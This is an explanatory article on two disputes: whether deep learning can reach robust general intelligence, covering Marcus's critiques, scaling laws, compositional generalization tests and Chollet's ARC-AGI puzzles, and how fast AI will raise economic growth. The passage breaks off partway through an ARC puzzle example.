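# Debates over the limits of deep learning and the pace of AI's economic impact

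## What the two disputes are about

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on two questions that people often confuse, although answering one does not settle the other. Computer scientists disagree about whether deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, can by itself produce a reliable general intelligence. Economists disagree about how quickly AI will change what countries produce, how productive workers are and which jobs exist.

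### How the systems learn

A deep learning system is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the answer to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. During training, a program measures the error of each output as a single number, uses calculus to find how a small change in each weight would affect that number, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a huge number of examples. Nobody writes the rules the network ends up with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a network for images,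 in which the first layers might learn to detect edges and deeper layers combine these into complex patterns such as faces.

A large language model (LLM) is first trained only to assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment in a text. Its error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next word, so the error is 0.69 if that probability was 50 percent and 4.6 if it was 1 percent. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The resulting model can continue any text plausibly, but the continuation may not be true or useful.

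Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer earns a reward or a penalty, and the training program adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely. The reward can depend on which answer people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that since January 2025 progress has come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from model size alone. This matters to the first dispute because an argument about networks that only predict text may not apply to networks that have also learned from checked answers.

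An agent is a model run in a loop by software called a harness. The harness gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes out an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks its next action. Harnesses make it harder to say what counts as "deep learning alone". When an LLM writes and runs a program to get an answer, ordinary code has done part of the work, so the success does not show what the network could have done without that code.

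### General and robust

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but definitions differ in important ways. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, requires AGI to have every human cognitive capability, up to the creativity of the best scientists and artists.

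*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower and more measurable bar, which is to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits a standard theory of human intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The paper notes that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90 percent overall but had no such memory would still be badly impaired. People who disagree about much else can share this definition, as the paper's co-authors include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning; Yoshua Bengio, one of its pioneers; and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

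How closely the two disputes are connected depends on the definition of AGI. A system that met OpenAI's test would outperform people at most paid work, so large economic effects would be hard to avoid for long. But a system could score 100 percent on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues while GDP barely moved, and they say they are not directly predicting automation or AI's spread through the economy. Forecasts also depend on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human review, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for "full automation of labor."

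Some researchers would stop measuring AI against humans altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful sense, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead.

The word "robust" adds a requirement of reliability. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) used "robust artificial intelligence" for a system, not necessarily superhuman, that applies what it knows to a wide range of problems systematically and reliably, and transfers what it learns from one context to another, as we would expect an ordinary adult to. He contrasted it with "pointillistic" intelligence, which succeeds in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look very similar. His example was a vision system that recognized school buses in general but missed one lying on its side on a snowy road.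 An average score does not measure how predictable a system's failures are. Two systems could each answer 95 of 100 questions correctly, but one might err only on questions that a user can recognize as hard, while the other might err on any question. An employer could let the first answer the easy questions unsupervised but would have to check every answer from the second.

### Measuring economic change

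Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP growth is its yearly percentage change, adjusted for inflation. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, expresses world output as population times average income per person, so output can grow simply because there are more people. The World Economic Forum's *Why economists and scientists disagree on long-term growth* (2018) lists the usual sources of growth as a larger labor force, more investment, and higher productivity, meaning more output from the same inputs thanks to new ideas.

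AI forecasts often use two measures of productivity. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. If a bakery buys a second oven and its bakers make more bread per hour, labor productivity rises because of the extra capital. If the bakers instead make more bread per hour with the same oven by planning the day better, both labor productivity and TFP rise.

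In the standard formula, growth in labor productivity, or output per hour, equals TFP growth plus capital's share of income times the growth in capital per hour. Suppose capital's share is one third and TFP rises by 1 percent. This raises the return on investment, so firms add equipment until capital per hour has grown as much as output per hour. If that growth is *g* percent, then *g* = 1 + *g*/3, which gives *g* = 1.5. The same AI forecast therefore looks about 50 percent larger when stated as labor productivity growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), a compendium of such estimates, includes one for the United States from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year of extra TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labor productivity growth.

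A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If growth goes from 2 percent to 3 percent, it has risen by 1 percentage point, or by 50 percent. Writers on AI often confuse the two. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) says Goldman Sachs projects that AI will add "1.5%" to annual productivity growth. The bank projected about 1.5 percentage points, which would double a growth rate of 1.5 percent. A 1.5 percent increase in that rate would raise it to about 1.52 percent.

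Small differences in growth rates matter because growth compounds. Income that grows at an annual rate *g* for *n* years ends up (1 + *g*)ⁿ times as large. The table assumes a constant population, so output and income per person grow at the same rate.

| Growth per year | Income after 15 years, as a multiple of today's | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.35 | 35 |
| 4.7 percent | 2 | 15 |
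| 16.6 percent | 10 | 4.5 |
| 30 percent | 51 | 2.6 |

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth over a decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year. At 2 percent annual growth, an ordinary rate for a rich country, people become about 35 percent richer in 15 years. Over the same period, their income doubles at 4.7 percent and grows tenfold at 16.6 percent. Economists call growth of roughly 20 to 30 percent a year "explosive". Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, calculated that at 20 percent a year children would grow up about 500 times richer than their parents. An increase of that size takes about 34 years at that rate.

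### From capability to use to output

What AI can do, how widely people use it for that, and how that use affects total output are three separate questions. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products and workflows, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. The gaps between these stages can be long, and productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around electric motors.

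Medical imaging is an example of the first gap. AI reads scans more accurately than most radiologists, according to AI Frontiers, but a hospital that wants to rely on it must deal with device regulators, malpractice liability and insurers' payment codes. The gap between use and output is easier to overlook. Copywriters make up about 0.17 percent of the American workforce, so even if all of them used an AI tool all day, GDP would hardly change. Output also depends on the work that AI does not speed up. If a firm writes contracts twice as fast but its clients' lawyers still take a month to read them, it may close no more deals than before.

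Cunningham quotes a calculation by the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that depends on each link. If generative AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive on average, and cognitive work accounts for 60 percent of the economy's value, output rises by 0.30 × 0.60 = 18 percent. The 30 percent figure depends on use as well as capability, because it is an average over all cognitive workers. If only half of them achieved that gain and the rest gained nothing, output would rise by 9 percent. The multiplication also assumes that slower tasks elsewhere don't hold the gains back. Two economists could therefore agree on every test score and still disagree about how widely AI will be used or whether other tasks will limit the gains.

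### Four combinations

Economic change could therefore be fast or slow whether AI is strong or limited. "Strong" here means AI that reaches or approaches AGI. A workable threshold for "fast" is that AI at least doubles productivity growth within about a decade.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects strong AI and fast change. Kahn reported that Amodei told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two years, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites his figure of 10 to 15 percent annual economic growth.

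Others accept that AI will become very capable but doubt that it will cause an economic boom. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2023) guessed that advanced AI would raise American growth by a quarter to a half of a percentage point. The columnist compared AI to the development of Korea, China and India, which brought a vast number of talented people into the world economy, yet American growth was still lower than in the 1960s. The analogy has a weakness, because a company can make as many copies of an AI researcher as its computing power allows, while a human scientist takes decades to raise and educate. But others share the columnist's doubts. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a survey that required economists to assume AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Their median forecast for growth by 2050 was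 still only 3.5 percent a year.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, expects AI to have limited abilities and to change the economy slowly, at least for now. He thinks it will do well at tasks with a clear measure of success and much less well at those that depend heavily on context, such as diagnosing a patient's cough. He estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.71 percent in total over ten years. In a Project Syndicate column, Acemoglu (2024) said he was confident only about the next decade and that it was basically impossible to predict what AI will do in 20 or 30 years.

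The view that AI will stay limited but change the economy quickly has the fewest defenders. Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast comes close to it. According to Cunningham's summary, the bank assumed that AI could handle tasks only up to level 4 on a 7-point difficulty scale, left out robots, and still arrived at its boost of 1.5 points a year. The fit is imperfect because the ten-year boost starts only after businesses have widely adopted the technology, and widespread adoption took about 20 years in the bank's historical comparisons. Nobody in this group predicts explosive growth. If people still had to do a large share of the work, the limited number of workers would hold back output.

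The two disputes are logically independent, though evidence on one can make an answer to the other more or less likely. Proof that AI could do all of a scientist's job would make rapid growth more likely without guaranteeing it. Experts seem to disagree more about the economic question. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* traced most of the disagreement over AI's effects to beliefs about what highly capable systems would do to the economy, and less to beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

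The meaning of "limited" also depends on which systems it describes. Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award for work on neural networks, says LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence, but he has high hopes for AI in general. He is building a different kind of system, trained on video to predict what happens in the physical world, and he told his Davos audience it would be "the next AI revolution".

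### AI systems in December 2026

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most experts agreed at the end of 2025 that AI could not carry out multi-day projects on its own or solve mathematics problems that need novel insight. Both judgments are now out of date. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and models have settled long-open problems in mathematics. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and more than a billion people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raised concerns about reliability, since systems that excelled on difficult benchmarks failed at some basic tasks and sometimes made up facts.

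## Gary Marcus's claim that deep learning is hitting a wall

Gary Marcus, who trained as a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks lack something human thought depends on. He made the best-known version of this argument in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that making language models bigger would not produce AGI, that their errors would persist, and that further progress would need hybrids of networks and symbols, meaning the explicit rules, variables and code that programmers write by hand. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later, and the essay became a standing joke among people who build AI. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus lists Elon Musk, Yann LeCun and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman among those who ridiculed it.

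### The argument from cognitive science

The argument predates the systems it now concerns. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that human thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A system of symbols has this property automatically, because it has one rule for combining a subject, a verb and an object, and any name can fill either role. A neural network isn't guaranteed to have it, and might learn one sentence without the other. They argued that a network without such a rule could not explain why human thought is systematic, and that a network with one was just another way of building a symbol system.

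In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus accepted that the brain is some kind of network and asked which kind. He argued that the mind needs variables, which are placeholders like the *x* in *f*(*x*) = *x*. The same operation applies whatever value the variable holds, including values nobody has tried before.

Marcus's favorite demonstration, first published in 1998, is a network that learns to copy binary numbers. Suppose it has four input units and four output units, one for each digit, with a hidden layer between them. It trains only on even numbers, which always end in 0 in binary, such as 0010, 0100 and 1010. After training, it correctly copies some even numbers it has never seen. But when given the odd number 1111, the network answers 1110, while people who have seen the same examples usually answer 1111.

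The last output unit fails because of how training changes the weights. In the simplest version of the method, the change in a weight is

change = learning rate × error at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit.

The right answer for the last output unit is 0 in every example, so any output above 0 gives a negative error. For example, with an output of 0.5, a hidden unit activity of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight connecting the two units changes by 0.1 × (−0.5) × 0.8 = −0.04. Every such update pushes the output unit further toward always giving 0. The last input unit is always at 0, so the updates to its outgoing weights are always zero, and those weights stay at their random starting values. The other three output units learn to copy, but each output unit has its own incoming weights, so this doesn't help the fourth.

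In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, Marcus distinguished interpolation from extrapolation. Networks do well near their training data and break down far from it. He thinks today's much deeper networks still have this weakness.

One reply is that the network made no mistake, given the evidence it had. "Copy three digits and then write 0" fits every training example as well as "copy all four digits" does. People prefer the second rule because they have a bias toward it, and a designer can give a network a similar bias. *The Algebraic Mind* itself notes that a network with a single input unit for the whole number, instead of one per digit, can learn to copy any value.

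The other reply is that modern language models, unlike the 1998 network, share weights across positions. A transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, applies the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns at one position carries over to the rest. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found small circuits in transformers that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. The circuits work even on random sequences. This copying is close to an operation on a variable, and the models learned it without being programmed to do it.

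### Testing whether networks can recombine what they know

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni made the dispute testable in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their dataset, SCAN, pairs 20,910 commands in a tiny invented language with sequences of actions. For example, "walk twice" means WALK WALK. SCAN tests compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts.

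When Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the standard language design of the time, on a random 80 percent of the commands, the networks got more than 99 percent of the rest right. In a harder test, the networks saw "jump" only by itself in training, along with every kind of combination for the other verbs, and then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". The best result was 1.2 percent correct. When "turn left" was held back instead, the networks did far better, at about 90 percent, because the action of turning left also occurs in many other commands. The networks also did badly on commands that required a longer sequence of actions than any in training.

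A child who learns a new verb can usually "do it twice" straight away, so this looked like strong support for Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus until Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed only the training of an ordinary transformer. They gave it a long series of small puzzles, each with its own made-up words and grammar, so memorizing a word's meaning in one puzzle did not help in the next. On new puzzles the network got about 82 percent of the answers right, compared with about 81 percent for 25 human volunteers, and its errors resembled theirs. It also solved the "jump" test almost perfectly, but still failed when the answers were longer than those in training.

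By then, a different approach had handled even the length problem. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) prompted an OpenAI model to break each SCAN command into simpler ones. With only 14 worked examples, the model scored at least 99 percent on every version of the test. But it wrote its answers in a programming shorthand, which an ordinary script expanded into the full list of actions, so either side can cite the result.

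### From ten concerns to a wall

*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) expanded Marcus's case to ten concerns, including that deep learning needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, did not inherently distinguish causation from correlation and gave answers that people could not fully trust. He wanted to keep deep learning but concluded that reaching AGI would require supplementing it with other techniques.

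In the 2022 essay, Marcus also questioned the "scaling laws" that AI companies were relying on, which are formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of training data. He objected that these were only observed regularities and might stop holding, just as Moore's law for computer chips had slowed.

The most influential formula came out the same month. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), researchers at DeepMind, trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted this curve to the results:

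L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or word fragment), N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The first term is the error that would remain however large the model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. The computation required is roughly proportional to N × D, so ten times as many weights and ten times as much data require about 100 times as much computation. The table starts from Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test the formula. The last column converts each error into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct next token.

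| Weights | Training tokens | Computing cost | Predicted error | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.937 | 14.4% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.814 | 16.3% |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.752 | 17.3% |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the error by 0.123, and the second lowers it by only 0.061. The exact numbers are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the data and put the minimum error at about 1.82, but the curve has the same shape.

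The scaling law predicts diminishing returns, so finding them does not refute it. Marcus and the people who believed in scaling disagreed about how much more a model can do when its error falls by a few hundredths, which the formula leaves out.

The formula also describes only one way of building a model, and better methods shift the whole curve. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the public designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The coding company Magic reports something similar at a larger scale in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Its error figures were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte of unseen code for four training runs, each apparently ten times larger than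 the last. The returns diminish here as well, but the third run matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the computing power.

### Why better prediction need not mean general intelligence

The error is an average over every word, and most words in a text have little to do with whether its conclusion is right. In a 1,000-word solution to a mathematics problem where only the final number is hard to predict, raising the probability a model gives the right number from 1 percent to 99 percent lowers the average error by just 0.0046. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower it by the same amount. The data also matter, since a model that predicts one company's code extremely well may still do poorly on questions about kitchens.

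Models with similar pre-training error can differ widely in ability. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training error but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes more generally that pre-training error does not depend on this later stage at all. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the lead author of an influential 2020 paper on scaling laws, so he is not making this point as a skeptic of deep learning.

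There is still a serious case that prediction matters most. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data. He backs this with figures that AI companies normally keep secret.

### What OpenAI's figures show

The figures measure how well OpenAI's models, before any later training, predict internal company code that was held back from training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists a log-perplexity, or average prediction error, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, below 0.8 for current models and about 0.76 for a newer one. These values correspond to a typical probability of 37 percent for GPT-3.5, 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for the newest model. Pachocki associates the newest model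 with breakthroughs on open mathematics problems, whose solutions began appearing one after another in a single company chat thread.

Cotra and Denain analyzed the figures for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Until February 2026, the error fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, getting from GPT-4's error to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

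Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the prediction error of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so the company's gains over that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. On its own, this would have seemed to support Marcus's claim. But GPT-4.5, a larger model from the same period, predicted about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Bigger models evidently could still predict better, but for a time OpenAI got more out of reinforcement learning.

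The fall in error in 2026 is hard to reconcile with a wall, though its cause remains disputed. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed its problems and applied all the accumulated research at once. If so, the flat period was due to engineering problems at one company, and the steep fall is partly catching up and may not last. Anthropic's error also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Techkoll reports that it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat, which fits gw's explanation.

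The measurement may be flawed. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but grants that the sample of held-out code was small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures are adjusted for that.

Two broad indexes of AI capabilities, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no break at the same point. According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, so test scores could keep rising while the prediction error stayed the same.

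The chart does not show how much computing power each model used, which is the missing information that matters most for Marcus's claim. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the chart as proof that pre-training still works, but would like to see it redrawn with computing power on the horizontal axis. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop in error came from scale rather than better methods. Pachocki also concedes that the lowest possible error is unknown. If it were 0.6, the move from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed almost half of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.3, only a quarter.

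### Is scaling enough?

Marcus later restated his prediction more narrowly, as the claim that "just adding more data and compute" to existing language models would not lead to AGI. In that form it was right, because the leading companies also needed reinforcement learning on checkable problems and extra computing time for each answer. Marcus takes this as confirmation that new techniques were necessary.

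But the essay's title was about deep learning, and the new techniques are still deep learning, since reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the same networks. A reader who took the title at face value in 2022 would not have expected such networks to settle long-open mathematics problems four years later. Marcus's early 2025 retrospective emphasized that nothing deserving the name GPT-5 yet existed and that reasoning models had improved mainly in coding and mathematics. The first point no longer holds, but the second still has some force, because computers can most easily check and reward answers in those subjects.

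### Are the systems still unreliable?

Marcus's second prediction was that models would keep making things up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guessed instead of admitting that it did not know. The firm reported a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

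These rates are the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model does not answer correctly, which include those it declines. If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59 percent would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 questions. The one with a rate of 4 percent would give one or two wrong answers and decline the other 38 or 39.

Marcus is right that guessing persists, and it is very common in some of the most capable models. But a gap of 59 to 4 percent between deep learning systems suggests that how much they guess depends heavily on how developers train them. That weakens the stronger claim in Hoffmann's interview that the failure is inherent in the technology.

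Long tasks give Marcus better evidence. On SWE-CoWork, a test of coding agents from November 2026, the best agents passed nearly two thirds of the individual checks but fully completed only 8 of 101 tasks, according to KIberblick. Missing any check fails the whole task, so if each check had an independent two-in-three chance of success, a task with six checks would succeed about 9 percent of the time. METR finds that the length of tasks agents can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, but few employers would call a 50 percent success rate reliable.

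### Do hybrids win, or do networks absorb the tools?

Marcus proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules, code or search. Hoffmann's interview explains it using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought. Language models resemble the fast, automatic system, classical AI resembles the slow, deliberate one, and people use both. Marcus thought combining the two approaches would solve only part of the problem.

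Whether this prediction has come true depends on what counts as a hybrid. Marcus counts R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because its training used a "rule-based reward system", a program that checked answers to certain problems. The program is clearly symbolic, but it was used only in training, and the model then solved new problems without it. Almost any modern system is a hybrid by such a loose standard, so the prediction could hardly have failed.

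Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison between hybrid systems and neural networks alone. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They were true hybrids, in which a neural network suggested steps and symbolic software verified them. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker during the contest. At least for problems of this kind, a network with enough training did not need symbolic software.

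Agents have since brought symbols back as tools. A model working on a hard problem may run code it has written, or submit a proof to a checker and repair the step that the checker rejects. Some models also invent a notation, as GPT-6 Astra did in its symbolic notes on François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. These systems are hybrids in the sense that exact code does part of the work, and a proof checker can guarantee that a proof is correct, which no network can do. Marcus can fairly claim credit for insisting that such tools would matter at a time when many researchers dismissed them.

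The network learned through training when to use a tool and what to write into it, however, so nobody had to design a symbolic reasoner and join it to the network. This division of labor differs somewhat from the one Marcus proposed. Fodor and Pylyshyn's old choice applies here, because if a network learns to handle symbols, one side can correctly say that thought needs symbols and the other that networks can learn them. The 2026 evidence supports the claim that symbols are useful much more strongly than the claim that engineers need to build them in. Testing models without the tools could narrow the question further. If a model's results on unfamiliar problems collapsed without code and a checker, the symbolic part would be doing essential reasoning. If the model only became slower and less accurate, the tools would be more like a person's pencil and calculator.

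### Will the business disappoint?

Marcus's economic prediction came later, in an August 2023 post asking whether generative AI would turn out to be a "dud". Marcus reasoned that companies using similar methods and data would end up with similar products and have to compete on price. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that this has happened, with OpenAI losing its clear lead, prices falling and profits remaining elusive. Much of that is fair. Marcus cites a reported $10 billion cost for developing a single family of Claude models, and says the big AI developers have never been demonstrably profitable apart from one subsidized quarter at Anthropic.

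Marcus has mostly been wrong so far about how the market would value AI companies. In the same post, from November 13, 2026, he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected, but says that the bubble seems to be popping and that Anthropic would be lucky to go public at $1.5 trillion. Six days later, Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at a price that valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). High share prices don't prove that a business is sound, and Marcus may yet be right about profits. But more than a billion people use these products, so "dud" is a poor description of them regardless of what their makers earn.

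### The bets and the goalposts

Marcus has put money on some of these views. In May 2022, after Musk said it would be surprising not to have AGI by 2029, Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet. Marcus would lose if, by the end of 2029, AI could do at least three of five things:

- understand a film
- answer questions about a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
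- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Others offered to add to the stake, but Musk never accepted, so there is no bet to settle.

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, accepted a later version of the bet. *Where Will AI Be at the End of 2027? A Bet* (2024) sets out their terms. If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 91 percent. The list keeps every task from 2022 except cooking. It adds learning new video games quickly, writing legal briefs and short biographies without inventing anything, and producing Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays and Nobel-level discoveries.

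The bet is still open. Checking proofs and writing long programs look far more achievable than they did when the two agreed on the terms, and a scientific discovery of the required quality no longer seems far-fetched. But Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two tasks. The books and screenplays are matters of taste, and if the judges reject them, AI must succeed at all of the other eight, several of which require reliability, not just an occasional brilliant result.

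Critics have long accused Marcus of changing his standards once models meet them. In *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, the writer Scott Alexander (2022) reviewed simple questions that Marcus had published as examples of what GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. In most cases the next model got them right, and Marcus then found new ones. Marcus replied in *What Does It Mean When an AI Fails?* (2022) that the individual questions had always been illustrations. He argued that models kept making the same kinds of mistake, and that fixing their errors on published examples did not show that they understood anything.

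The charge that Marcus shifts his claims is weakest where he wrote the test down in advance. His film test dates from a 2014 proposal and appears almost unchanged in Hoffmann's interview, and his bet with Brundage keeps four of the five tasks he offered to Musk. The charge is stronger for his slogans, because "deep learning" has become "pure scaling of LLMs" and "neurosymbolic" now also covers a program that checks a neural network's output.

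## François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests of learning something new

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the deep learning library Keras, shares much of Marcus's skepticism about scaling and turned it into a test that anyone can take. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that AI researchers were measuring how well a system performed a task when they should have measured how efficiently it learned a new one. His series of puzzles for measuring this, ARC-AGI, is now in its third version. AI systems did badly on each version at first, but by November 2026 the best ones scored above 95 percent on all three.

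### Skill and intelligence

Chollet argues that developers can make a system skilled at a task without making it intelligent. A program that stored the best move for every possible chess position would play perfectly without having learned anything. Training on an enormous number of examples can have a similar effect, because the system then rarely encounters a situation unlike those in its training. High skill is therefore weak evidence of intelligence unless we also know what knowledge the system started with and how much training it needed.

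In simplified form, Chollet's definition is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Generalization difficulty is the share of a task's solution that is missing from the simplest rule that fits the training examples. Priors are the relevant knowledge built into the system, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Suppose two systems reach full skill, counted as 1, on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1, while the second needs 4.9 and scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 4.9) = 0.1, although it performs equally well.

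Chollet measures these quantities by the length of the shortest possible computer programs. Nobody can calculate that length in general, so the formula cannot score a real system, and ARC-AGI is the practical substitute. Every puzzle has its own rule, which limits how much practice helps. The rules depend only on "core knowledge" that nearly all people share, such as knowing that objects persist and that a shape has an inside and an outside.

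Chollet's definition of intelligence matters more to the debate over deep learning's limits than to the debate over the pace of AI's economic impact. An accounting firm would pay for a model that needed a million examples to learn bookkeeping. It would care about learning efficiency only where the work keeps changing or examples are scarce.

### A puzzle and a game

Versions 1 and 2 consist of grid puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is one pair from a version 1 puzzle, with Y for yellow and a dot for black:

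```
Input      Output
Y . Y      Y . Y . . . Y . Y
. . .      . . . . . . . . .
. Y .      . Y . . . . . Y .
           . . . . . . . . .
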